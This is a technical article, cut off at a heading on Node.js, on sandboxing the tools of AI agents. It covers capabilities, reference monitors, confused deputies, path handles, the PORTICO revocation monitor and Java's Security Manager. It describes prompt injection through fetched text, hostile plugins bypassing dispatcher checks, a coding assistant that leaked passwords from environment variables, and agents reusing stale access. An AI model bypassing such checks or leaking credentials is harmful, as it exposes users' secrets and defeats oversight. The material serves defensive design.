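# Capability-based sandboxing of AI agent tools: in-process grants, WebAssembly, bubblewrap and brokers

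## AI agent tools and the authority they run with

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A tool is a program or function that the agent calls to act on the world, such as a file reader or a shell command. On most computers, a tool runs with every permission of the person who started the agent, so a program that adds up invoices can also open that person's private keys. A sandbox is a boundary that limits what a running program can reach. In a capability-based sandbox, a tool starts with no access and receives specific capabilities for each job. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource, such as one folder, and carries the right to use it.

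### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The host, the trusted program that runs the agent, turns some of that text into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works on a user's files, mail and calendar. The host builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, whatever it has stored about the user, and the new request, and sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the host extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or the host reaches a maximum number of steps. For example, to put next week's weather in a spreadsheet, the model calls a weather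 tool, receives the forecast in the next round, and then calls a tool to write the file.

When a model proposes a tool call, the host can refuse it only before the tool starts. After that, what the tool can do depends on its permissions.

Tool results also go into the same list as the user's request. When a tool fetches a web page, the model reads text written by a stranger, and that text can steer its next call, an attack known as prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four agents they examined.

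### Functions, plugins, shell commands and tool servers

The simplest tool is a function in the host's own code. A plugin is code, often from another author, that the host loads and runs in the same process as its own functions. For a shell command, the host starts a command interpreter as a separate program and passes it a line of text that the model wrote. The model can therefore use a single shell tool to run any program on the machine.

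A tool server is a separate program that offers tools over a protocol, most often the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client for each server, and a server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service. The specification makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent, and it holds that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. (The protocol also uses the word "capability", for a feature that a client or server declares it supports, which is a different thing from a permission.)

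For a local server, this separation covers the conversation but does not protect the machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the common case in which the client launches the server and communicates with it over standard input and output. Both programs may run with equivalent privilege, and a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy adds that this channel "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

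These arrangements look much alike to the model. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) uses one interface to register built-in tools, tools that the host injects, tools reached through a protocol, and plugin hooks, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. It also registers skills, which Pirch and colleagues describe as written instructions for reaching a goal. A skill does not execute, but it can include programs that are installed with it.

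Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for an agent host, classifies operations by who chooses the inputs that matter and how tightly the host limits the effects. A tool's name and packaging don't determine how much it can do. A function named "fetch" is fairly harmless when it contacts one address that the host has fixed, but if the model can supply any address, the same function gives the model open network access.

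### Processes and what they inherit

Five operating-system terms recur in designs for containing tools. A process is a running program together with its memory and the resources it has open. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems defines a process's address space as the range of memory locations that the process and its threads can refer to (The Open Group, 2024). A system call is a request from a process to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for something the process cannot do alone, such as opening a file. A file descriptor is the small number that the kernel returns when a process opens a file or connection. The process passes this number in later calls to use that file or connection. An environment variable is a string of the form "name=value" that a program receives when it starts.

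Processes have separate address spaces, so one cannot ordinarily read another's memory, though debugging interfaces sometimes allow this between two processes of the same user. A function or plugin that runs inside its host's process shares the host's address space. It can read a password the host holds in memory and overwrite the permissions the host has recorded for it. Grida's document therefore treats code in the same process as sharing memory, file descriptors, credentials and the privileges the kernel gives the process, however the program labels its parts.

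A shell command or a local tool server has its own address space, which protects the host's memory. However, according to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables, so each tool the host starts receives these credentials unless the host clears them first.

### Ambient authority in an invoice summariser

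Suppose a bookkeeper runs an agent on a Linux laptop and installs a third-party invoice summariser. The summariser has to read one client's invoice folder and write one report. It also has to get exchange rates from one web service and send that service a token, a secret string that identifies the bookkeeper's account. The laptop also holds another client's files and an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to remote servers.

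| Resource | What the task needs | What the summariser can do with the bookkeeper's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The client's invoice folder | Read | Read, change and delete |
| The report | Write one file | Write any file that the bookkeeper can write |
| The exchange-rate service | Send requests with one token | Copy the token and send it to any address |
| The SSH key | Nothing | Read and copy |
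| The other client's files | Nothing | Read, change and delete |

The right-hand column follows from how Unix-like systems control file access. When the summariser tries to open the SSH key, the kernel checks whether the user the process runs as may read the file. That user is the bookkeeper, who has permission, so the call succeeds. The check doesn't take into account the invoice task or which program made the request.

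These permissions are ambient authority, meaning that a program has them because of the user it runs as, not because anyone granted them for the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists the usual forms for cloud agents: credentials in environment variables or attached files, the right to run commands, network access, and the ability to change files and databases that outlast the session. Goel models an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment they run in and P the authority available to them. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and is passed on through calls to T. For the summariser, that excess is the difference between the second and third columns of the table.

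Agents do use such excess authority. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave it a task in an environment that contained secrets. Without mitigations, it behaved unsafely in all ten runs. The damage can also continue after the tool exits. A summariser that can write anywhere in the bookkeeper's home directory can edit the script that sets up each new shell, which changes the environment of programs that start the next day.

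An older remedy is to run the tool under its own user account. If the file permissions are right, the tool cannot read the SSH key, but somebody must arrange access to the invoice folder for each job, and an ordinary account does not limit outgoing connections.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The standard test for a mechanism that confines programs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson was worried about a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs, which is roughly the position of a hostile tool on the bookkeeper's laptop. He proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do.

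Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off. It must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured, because otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the other two requirements.

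The report applied the test to a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also already broken into the operating system several times.

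The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for a security boundary to hold. For a plugin running in the host's process, it includes the host, every library the host loads and the plugin itself, since any of them can undo the protection. Moving the plugin into a separate, properly confined process removes it from the trusted computing base.

Many current agents do badly by this standard. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents often keep model output, tool execution and file access control in a single trust domain. Some of the agents' rules exist only as text in the model's instructions, which later text in the conversation can override. An instruction to stay out of the other client's folder is thus neither tamperproof nor always invoked.

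The Linux kernel comes closer, because a process has to go through it to open a file and an ordinary process cannot rewrite it. But the kernel is too large. Its source runs to tens of millions of lines, much of it device drivers, and no one has verified all of it. Its default rule is also too broad. The kernel checks the summariser's request for the SSH key and correctly determines that the bookkeeper may read it. Containing the summariser therefore requires a narrower rule as well as a checker that the tool cannot bypass.

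### Faulty, misdirected and hostile tools

Anderson (1972) argued in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that a system which survives buggy programs may not survive malicious ones, since the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack. With agents, a tool's code can also be sound while the instructions it receives are harmful.

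A faulty tool can expose data through a bug. Goel gives the example of a build tool that fails and prints an error log containing access keys, which the agent then reads as an ordinary result. The invoice summariser might follow a link inside the permitted folder to the other client's files.

A tool is misdirected when it correctly carries out a request that its caller should not have made. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, then read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. No attacker was involved, and the command that listed the variables presumably worked as its developers intended. An attacker can cause the same result by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read.

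A hostile tool is one whose author, or whoever now controls its updates, means harm. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in Docker's product for isolating agents. A malicious update to a third-party kit that the user had already approved could redirect the user's keys to an attacker's server. Docker has fixed the flaw, but the case suggests that approving a tool at installation does not give lasting protection. Pirch and colleagues also cite a count by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal of hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026, so hostile extensions are common enough to plan for.

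The same boundary can stop one of these and miss another. Suppose the host refuses any call that names a folder other than the permitted one. If text in an invoice misleads the model into asking the summariser to read the other client's files, the host blocks the call. But a hostile summariser can accept the permitted folder and then open the SSH key with its own system call, which the host doesn't check. The faulty summariser that follows a stray link also gets past the host, unless the host checks where each link leads.

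Operating-system confinement can block all of these reads, but it cannot distinguish a good report from a bad one. A summariser that writes wrong totals into the report is still acting within its authority, whether the cause is a bug, a misled model or a hostile author. The assumptions behind security advice therefore matter. Goel's analysis assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that attackers cannot change the agent's code, so a defence that suffices under those assumptions may fail against a hostile plugin.

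### Four designs for the boundary

With in-process enforcement, the host checks each proposed call against its grants, the recorded decisions about what each tool may do, and then runs the tool in the host's own process. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes such a check for coding agents. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose code can affect the outside world only through functions the host supplies. IronClaw, one of the agents Pirch and colleagues studied, runs many of its tools in WebAssembly. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts an ordinary tool inside new namespaces. Namespaces are a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of files, network, processes or users, so the SSH key need not appear in the tool's view. A broker is a component outside the tool's isolation that holds a resource, such as the exchange-rate token. It either acts on the tool's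 request or hands over something narrower, such as a single open file.

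## What a capability is, and how it differs from a grant

A grant is a record that some component has to look up. If the bookkeeper's host has stored the line "the summariser may read client A's invoices", that line has no effect until the host reads it and compares it with what the summariser is trying to do. A capability is something the program holds and uses directly. If the host opens the invoice folder and gives the summariser the resulting file descriptor, the summariser passes that descriptor to the kernel, which reads from the folder. A host can use both by checking its grants once, when a job starts, and then handing over a capability for each resource the grants allow.

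### The 1966 definition

*Early Capability Architectures* dates the term "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn described a hypothetical operating system for running many users' programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates what the computation may do with it, such as read it, read and write it, or execute it without reading it as data. The program gives the system an entry's position in the list, and the system finds the object, so the program never handles the entry itself. If the position has no entry, or the program tries to write to a segment it may only read, the system suspends the program and notifies the computation that set it up.

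This arrangement makes a capability unforgeable. A program can make up any number, but the number only selects from a list that the program cannot change. Unix file descriptors work similarly. Descriptor 5 works for a process only because the kernel has recorded an open file under that number for it. If the summariser writes "5" in its report, readers gain no access to anything.

Most operating systems use access-control lists instead of capabilities. Permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell lists what the program may do with the file. A capability system gives each program its row, while an access-control list is a column kept with the file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two arrangements are not equivalent, although they look so in the table. A capability both identifies a file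 and grants permission to use it. An access-control list only lists who may use the file, so a program has to identify the file separately, usually by its path. The list's subjects also have to be named in advance, and in practice they are users, not individual running programs, so the kernel on the bookkeeper's laptop treats the summariser's request for the SSH key like a request from the bookkeeper.

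The exchange-rate token is a weaker capability, because anyone who reads the string can use it. Miller and colleagues call systems that use such strings password capability systems. If a system does not distinguish passing a capability from passing data, a program can leak a right through any channel that carries data. For an agent, the conversation with the model is one such channel. Once the token appears in a tool's result, it can end up in a report, a search query or the arguments of the next tool call.

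Programmers also use the word "capability" for things closer to grants. POSIX capabilities are flags that divide up an administrator's powers. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a program change the ownership of any file, so it does not refer to a specific file. pkg.go.dev's *capability* (2026) documents a Go package for agents whose central type is a list of action names. Before an action runs, the package checks whether its name is on the list. This check is useful, but the list gives the tool no reference to hold, and an action's name does not identify the file it will affect. If the host does not attach a list to the run, even by mistake, the package allows every action.

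### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy told it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story". The program at fault was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to record which features of the programming language people used in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let a program write files in its own directory.

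The company kept its billing records in a file called BILL in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had home files license. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered several repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the code was written before the name "SYSX" existed, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing each time a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct until the staff gave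 the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it. It was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output. But it made both requests the same way, with a file name, and couldn't specify which authority to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Someone can trick it into using its own authority for a caller who lacks that authority.

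The developers first added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on the user's authority, and the request would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect more than files. The rules were already hard to follow; the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

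In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. The user supplies a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no capability for writing to it, so the compiler does not need to check file names.

Agent tools are often in the compiler's position. Suppose the invoice summariser is allowed to write to its own data folder, where it saves exchange rates, and the model chooses the file name for each report. A line of text in an invoice could lead the model to give a report the same name as the file of saved rates.

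### The invoice folder as a path and as a handle

Permission strings vary in how much they allow. If a host records "fs:read" for the summariser, the summariser may read every file that the bookkeeper can. Recording a path, such as `/home/bookkeeper/invoices/client-a`, allows less, but the host still checks access by comparing text.

With a path, the host begins each read by checking that the requested name starts with the permitted path. Then the host or the tool passes the name to the kernel, which looks it up one folder at a time and opens whatever it finds. A name can pass the check and still lead to the wrong file. It may contain "..", which means the parent folder, so a name that starts in client A's folder can lead outside it. It may also pass through a symbolic link, a small file that redirects the kernel to another path. If client A's folder contains a link to client B's folder,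 a name that goes through the link passes the check, and the kernel opens client B's invoices.

A better check follows every link to find where the name leads, then compares the result with the permitted path. This handles both problems as long as nothing changes before the kernel opens the file. But the host looks up the name when it checks, and the kernel looks it up again when it opens the file. If another program replaces a subfolder with a link after the first lookup and before the second, the host approves one of client A's files and the kernel opens one of client B's. This is a race between check and use. Repeating the check just before the kernel opens the file shortens the interval but does not remove it.

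With a handle, the host opens client A's folder once, at the start of the job, and keeps the descriptor. The descriptor refers to the folder itself, so the host can safely keep using it even if another program renames the folder or puts a link in its old place. Each later request consists of the descriptor and a relative name, such as `march/0412.pdf`, and the kernel begins the lookup inside the folder.

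A folder's descriptor does not necessarily confine a program to that folder. With `openat`, the older system call for opening files relative to a descriptor, ".." and symbolic links can still lead outside. If the path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the root of the file system, `openat` ignores the descriptor. *openat2(2)*, in the Linux manual pages, describes a stricter call available since Linux 5.6. If the caller sets the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag, the lookup fails as soon as any part of the path leads outside the folder. Absolute paths and symbolic links to absolute paths also fail. The kernel applies the rule during the same lookup that opens the file, so there is no interval between check and use. If other programs are moving folders during the lookup and the kernel cannot be sure that a ".." stayed inside, it returns an error and the caller may try again.

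RESOLVE_BENEATH currently also blocks Linux's "magic links", which are mostly in the directory that describes running processes and can lead to objects outside a container. The Linux manual pages warn that this may change and advise callers to set a separate flag to block them. Another flag stops a lookup from crossing into a different file system attached inside the folder. None of these flags helps with a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. If one of client B's invoices has a second name in client A's folder, the kernel opens the file because the lookup never leaves the folder.

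The rule is also easy to implement wrongly. An earlier FreeBSD flag of this kind had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced it with one based on the Linux version. `openat` ignores flags that the kernel does not recognise, but `openat2` returns an error, so a program that depends on a newer protection can detect that it is missing and fail closed.

### Directory handles in a programming library

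Rust programs can get the same behaviour from a library called cap-std. Its main type, `Dir`, represents an open directory. A program can use a `Dir` to open `the/thing.txt` inside it, but not to open `../hidden.txt` or follow a link that leads outside. Network access works similarly. A `Pool` is a set of addresses, and a connection succeeds only if its address and port are in the set.

*Introducing cap-std, a capability-based version of the Rust standard library*, by the library's author, sunfishcode, explains the library's purpose with a short function that writes a greeting to a file in a temporary directory. The ordinary version receives the file's name as text and joins it to the directory's path, so a name with enough ".."s could make it overwrite the user's SSH key. The cap-std version receives a `Dir` along with the name, and the same name produces an error. A reader can also see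 from the function's declaration which directory it works in. On Linux the library uses `openat2` where it can. On other systems it looks up each part of the path separately, with a method that stays correct while other programs rename files or directories.

The first `Dir` has to come from code that still has ordinary permissions. In cap-std, a function that opens a directory from a plain path takes an extra `AmbientAuthority` argument. The argument does nothing when the program runs, but a reviewer can search for it to find every place where the program relies on the user's general permissions.

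The handle protects a benign summariser from bad names and stray links, but it can't confine a malicious one, which can call Rust's standard file functions instead. As sunfishcode notes, the library "isn't a sandbox for arbitrary Rust code". WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly, applies the same directory rule to every file access a program makes.

### Narrowing, delegation and revocation

A program that holds a capability can often pass on a weaker version of it. Dennis and Van Horn included this operation so that programmers could test code likely to be faulty without endangering their permanent files. The testing system creates a separate C-list for the program under test and copies selected capabilities into it with an instruction called `grant`. The testing system can reduce the permitted actions, for example from reading and writing to reading alone, but cannot pass on anything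 its own capabilities do not already imply. A matching instruction, `ungrant`, erases an entry from the tested program's list.

Designers of agent hosts apply the same principle to recorded grants. The `Narrow` operation in the Go package on pkg.go.dev gives a child run only the actions that appear in both its parent's grant and its own request. Grida's design uses a similar intersection for subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. It also prevents credentials from being delegated by default, so a subagent with the parent's file access does not also receive the parent's passwords.

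Miller and colleagues argue that in most real capability systems, a program can pass a capability only along a connection it already has. They are answering critics who say that capabilities spread without control because anyone who has one can give it away. To give the invoice folder to another program, the summariser needs a capability for the folder and one for that program. If the host provides no connection between them, the summariser cannot pass the folder on. Unix descriptors come close to this model, since processes can send them to one another through a socket, but ordinary file permissions decide who may connect to the socket.

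The same paper also answers the objection that nobody can take a capability back. Instead of giving the summariser a capability for the folder, the host can give it one for a small intermediary object that forwards each request. When the job ends, the host tells the intermediary to stop forwarding. The summariser can then no longer use that capability to reach the folder, and neither can any program it shared the capability with. This technique dates back to at least 1974.

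An ordinary file descriptor has no such intermediary. The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, so removing them later does not affect a process that already has the file open. Linux also has no general call for taking a descriptor back from another process. To revoke access in the middle of a job, the host has to stop the tool or put its own program between the tool and the file.

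### PORTICO: closing access when a step ends

A coding agent often needs a file for one step but keeps access to it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that withdraws this access when the step is over. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. A written contract for the task allows the agent to use the first file and its test from the start, allows it to ask for the second file, and forbids it from using a file of packaging notes.

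Access to the second file goes through a cycle of request, grant, invocation and closure. The model requests access, and the monitor compares the request with the contract. If a rule matches, the monitor issues opaque handles for that file, which appear among the model's options at its next turn. At this point no tool has read or changed the file. The model then invokes a read or write tool with a handle. When the test passes, the monitor closes the grant, removes the handles from the model's options and rejects any later call that uses them. The monitor closes a grant only after a trusted event, such as the result of a test it launched, and does not act on a statement by the model that the step is complete.

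To measure the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the step that needed it had ended. PORTICO rejected every attempt and the other version permitted them all, although both had completed the task every time. In six scripted cases, the agent tried to write through an old handle after closure. PORTICO executed none of these writes, while the other version executed all six. Six more cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gave the same result for file writes, changes to version-control data and network requests.

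These figures show that the mechanism works as designed, but the result was almost certain, since a monitor that never revokes a handle has no basis for refusing it. Completion rates are better evidence of whether revocation is practical. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, against 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. In a further test on real software repositories, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version without revocation completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes this gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and to models that did not ask again.

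PORTICO also assumes that tools cannot bypass the monitor, which is one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Its handles limit what the model can ask a tool to do, but they do not remove any permissions from the tool's own process, so another mechanism has to enforce this requirement.

### Whether capabilities prevent confused deputies

Capabilities prevent confused deputies only if the deputy uses the caller's handle for the caller's request. The summariser in the earlier example has its own data folder, which holds the saved exchange rates. If the host gives it a handle for the report and it writes the summary through that handle, an instruction in an invoice can't redirect the summary to the saved rates. But if the summariser instead accepts a file name from the model and opens that name in the data folder, a misled model can make it overwrite the rates. Each access uses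 a valid capability and `openat2` keeps each lookup inside the folder, but neither prevents the overwrite, because the summariser is using its own authority for someone else's request.

Miller and colleagues make a similar point with keys. Someone who uses a key only for the purpose it was given for is safe, but someone who tries every key on the ring until the door opens can be a confused deputy. They conclude that removing ambient authority lets programmers avoid the problem but doesn't guarantee that they will. *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* formally defines when a program is free of these attacks and proves that capabilities cannot prevent all of them.

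Under a strict rule, a deputy would accept only capabilities from its callers, never names. The mailing-list post *Confused deputy* calls this a severe restriction that many normal programs will not satisfy, but adds that most of those programs are not vulnerable anyway.

The rule is especially hard to follow for agents, because a language model cannot hold a capability. It outputs text, so it must refer to a file by name or label, and the host acts as a deputy when it turns that text into a handle. If the host looks up the name with all of the bookkeeper's permissions, it makes the compiler's mistake. Looking up the name only among the current task's handles is safer. PORTICO does this with its labels, so a model cannot use a forbidden file even if it has the file's path.

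Even a tool that uses every handle correctly can do harm by combining them. The summariser is allowed to read client A's invoices and contact the exchange-rate service, so it could put invoice details in its requests to that service. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar case, in which an agent reads from an internal service, summarises the data and leaks it in a report it has permission to write. They propose an operating system that ties each capability to a declared task and tracks where data came from. The system would have to judge whether an action suits the task, which is much harder than checking whether a file is inside a folder.

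### Two questions that sort the designs

Designs for containing a tool differ in whether the tool's code can reach the checker, or the resources behind it, without going through the check. They also differ in whether the tool holds a handle and uses it directly or asks another component to perform the action. These two differences are independent, as these examples show.

| | The tool holds a handle | The tool asks for an action |
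|---|---|---|
| **Its code can reach the checker or the resources** | A plugin in the host's process receives a `Dir` for the invoice folder | A plugin in the host's process asks the host to read an invoice, and the host checks its grants |
| **Its code cannot reach them** | A WebAssembly module receives a handle for the invoice folder | A confined summariser asks a broker for today's exchange rate |

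Whether the boundary stops a hostile tool depends on what the tool's code can reach. When an operation must stay within its limits even if its validation has a bug, Grida's design offers the choice of moving it into a narrower compartment or giving it handles instead of paths. Both can work against a bug, but only the compartment works against a hostile plugin.

Whether a tool holds a handle or sends requests affects how much control the host keeps during the job. A tool with a handle for the invoice folder can read any invoice without asking the host again, and the handle may be hard to withdraw. A broker can check each request and stop fulfilling them whenever its policy changes. But a broker, like Hardy's compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of a less trusted caller, so its author has to make sure that a request can't direct that authority at the wrong resource.

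Bubblewrap belongs in the lower row of the table if the host configures it properly, but it does not fit neatly into either column. The confined tool still opens files by path, and it still has ambient authority within its reduced view. If that view contains both clients' folders, a summariser working for client A can read client B's invoices too.

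## Checking grants inside the tool's own process

An agent host can enforce its grants with ordinary code that runs just before each tool call. This is the easiest boundary to add, since it needs no support from the operating system. But the tool runs in the same process as the code that checked the call and shares its memory and permissions.

### From manifest to function call

A tool's author usually supplies a manifest, a file that declares the tool's name, its arguments and the permissions it needs. The host reads the manifest, applies the user's choices and records a grant, which may be narrower than the author requested. When the model proposes a call, the host's dispatcher compares the call with the grant. If the call is within the grant, the dispatcher looks up the tool's function and runs it.

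For the invoice summariser, the steps could look like this:

```
# Manifest: the summariser's author writes this
manifest = {
    tool:  "summarise_invoices",
    needs: ["read one invoice folder",
            "write one report",
            "contact the exchange-rate service"]
}

# Grant: the host records this for the job
grants["summarise_invoices"] = {
    folder:  "/home/bookkeeper/invoices/client-a",
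    report:  "/home/bookkeeper/reports/client-a.txt",
    service: "rates.example"
}

# Dispatcher: runs each time the model proposes a call
function dispatch(call):
    grant = grants[call.tool]
    if grant is missing:                          refuse
    if not is_inside(call.folder, grant.folder):  refuse
    if call.report != grant.report:               refuse
    run = registry[call.tool]
    return run(call.folder, call.report)

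# Tool: an ordinary function in the same process
function summarise_invoices(folder, report):
    invoices = read_files(folder)
    rates    = get_rates()
    write_file(report, add_up(invoices, rates))
```

If text in an invoice misleads the model into naming client B's folder, `is_inside` returns false and the summariser never starts. If the host has no grant for the tool, the dispatcher refuses the call.

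The grant also lists the exchange-rate service, but the dispatcher never uses that entry. The model does not choose the service, so there is no argument to check against the grant. The summariser contacts whatever address its author wrote into `get_rates`. Similarly, `read_files` and `write_file` work on any path the bookkeeper can use, without checking the grant.

According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the host finds plugins, reads their manifests and decides which to enable. It then loads each enabled plugin's code into its own process and runs a `register` function, through which the plugin adds its tools to a central registry. The registry rejects conflicts, such as two plugins claiming the same provider name. These rules cover what a plugin registers, and OpenClaw warns that its rules on which component owns what do not sandbox plugins.

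### Code that never meets the check

A dispatcher can enforce grants only on code that has to go through it. Code in the host's process can bypass the dispatcher, call the operating system directly, and read and change the host's memory. A grant therefore records what the host expects of a tool but does not limit what a hostile tool does.

A check binds only code that passes through it, which is nearly a restatement of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor must always be invoked. The dispatcher above runs once for each proposed call. It does not run when the summariser opens a file or when the host first loads the summariser. In most languages, loading a module runs some of its code, so a hostile plugin can act before the model has proposed anything. Grida therefore treats installing an extension, enabling it, giving it network access and permitting a call as four separate grants.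 Its design document notes that checking a tool's arguments cannot contain what an extension does while starting up.

A host can make a check cover more code by moving the check closer to the resource. For example, it could offer plugins a version of `read_files` that checks the grant on every read. OpenClaw describes two such tools in a post on the direction of its security work. One is fs-safe, a library of file functions that work only within a given folder. The other, Proxyline, sends the host process's network traffic through a proxy, where the operator can block addresses. Both help with code that goes through them, but a hostile plugin can use any other route to the kernel that is left open. It can call the language's own file functions instead of fs-safe, and raw sockets, native modules and some child processes can bypass Proxyline.

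A plugin's language determines how much of the host's memory it can reach. A plugin written in C can read any address in the process. A JavaScript or Python plugin cannot normally name an address, but it can change objects that the host shares with it, replace functions that other modules call, and load native code that has no such restriction. A plugin that replaced `is_inside` with a function that always returns true would switch off the folder check for every tool. JavaScript and Python also give each module functions for opening files and connections. The premise therefore holds for ordinary plugins in these languages, but it fails for interpreters whose programs cannot express a system call.

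An attacker can also take over a tool that wasn't hostile when the bookkeeper installed it. If the summariser reads PDF files with a native library that has a memory bug, an attacker may be able to use a crafted invoice to run code inside the process. The attacker then has the same access as a hostile plugin.

One possible fix is for the operating system to restrict the whole host process, so that the kernel also blocks some direct calls. Grida calls this host containment and recommends it as protection against bugs in the host's own functions. Host containment does not separate one tool from another, because the process must keep every permission that the host or any of its tools needs. If the host does jobs for both of the bookkeeper's clients, every plugin can reach both invoice folders.

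Another approach is to inspect plugins before loading them. OpenClaw's plugin registry, ClawHub, combines malware scanners, source code analysis and human moderators. Inspection may keep a hostile plugin out, but it does not restrict one that gets through.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager is the longest trial of permission checks inside a process, and its design was much stronger than checks in a dispatcher. It was part of Java from the first release and put the checks in the library functions that open files and connections. Java's memory safety also kept ordinary programs from reading arbitrary addresses, and the Security Manager could stop them from loading native code.

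OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the manager's removal, describes how it grew. The manager's designers wanted to contain applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, so they could feasibly put a check before each sensitive operation. The manager refused applets access to resources such as files and gave local code full access. Java 1.2 replaced this division with specific permissions for each body of code.

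Under the new scheme, the manager allowed a sensitive operation only if all the code that had led up to it had permission. If a Java version of the summariser calls a library to draw a chart, and the library opens a font file, both need permission to read fonts. This rule stops a program with few permissions from using a trusted library as a confused deputy, but the host also has to give the summariser a permission that its own code never uses. To avoid this, a library can have the manager check only the library's permissions, but its author then has to make sure that no caller can misuse them.

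Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, counted over 1,000 methods in the Java platform that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own. Even getting the local time could require a raised permission, because Java reads its time-zone data from a file. Each of those 1,200 methods used its own authority for a caller that might lack it, as Hardy's compiler did, so the maintainers had to consider this when reviewing every change to them. The platform had about 4,000 tests for the Security Manager, some of which checked that applets could no longer escape the sandbox in ways that had once worked.

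Few developers used the manager. It could not restrict only a few resources, so an application that needed to read one folder also needed permission for everything else it did. According to OpenJDK's proposal, the checks were also slow, and many developers granted all permissions because that was easiest. Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that enabled the manager granted all permissions too.

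Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager. If a user tries to start a program with it, Java prints an error and exits instead of running the program unprotected. Mullan and Buckley advise sandboxing Java programs from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system controls. Some developers had used the manager only to intercept certain library calls, without a full set of permissions, much as a dispatcher does. Mullan and Buckley write that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways" around such interception.

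Much of this evidence concerns the burden of the checks and how little they were used, and part of it does not apply to agent tools. The summariser performs only a few kinds of operation, so its list of permissions would be short. The maintenance problem does apply, because every library function that reaches a resource needs a correct check, and a hostile tool can exploit any function that lacks one. Most agent hosts also start with less protection than Java had, since they have a dispatcher but no checks in the libraries below it.

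### Node.js and the seat belt

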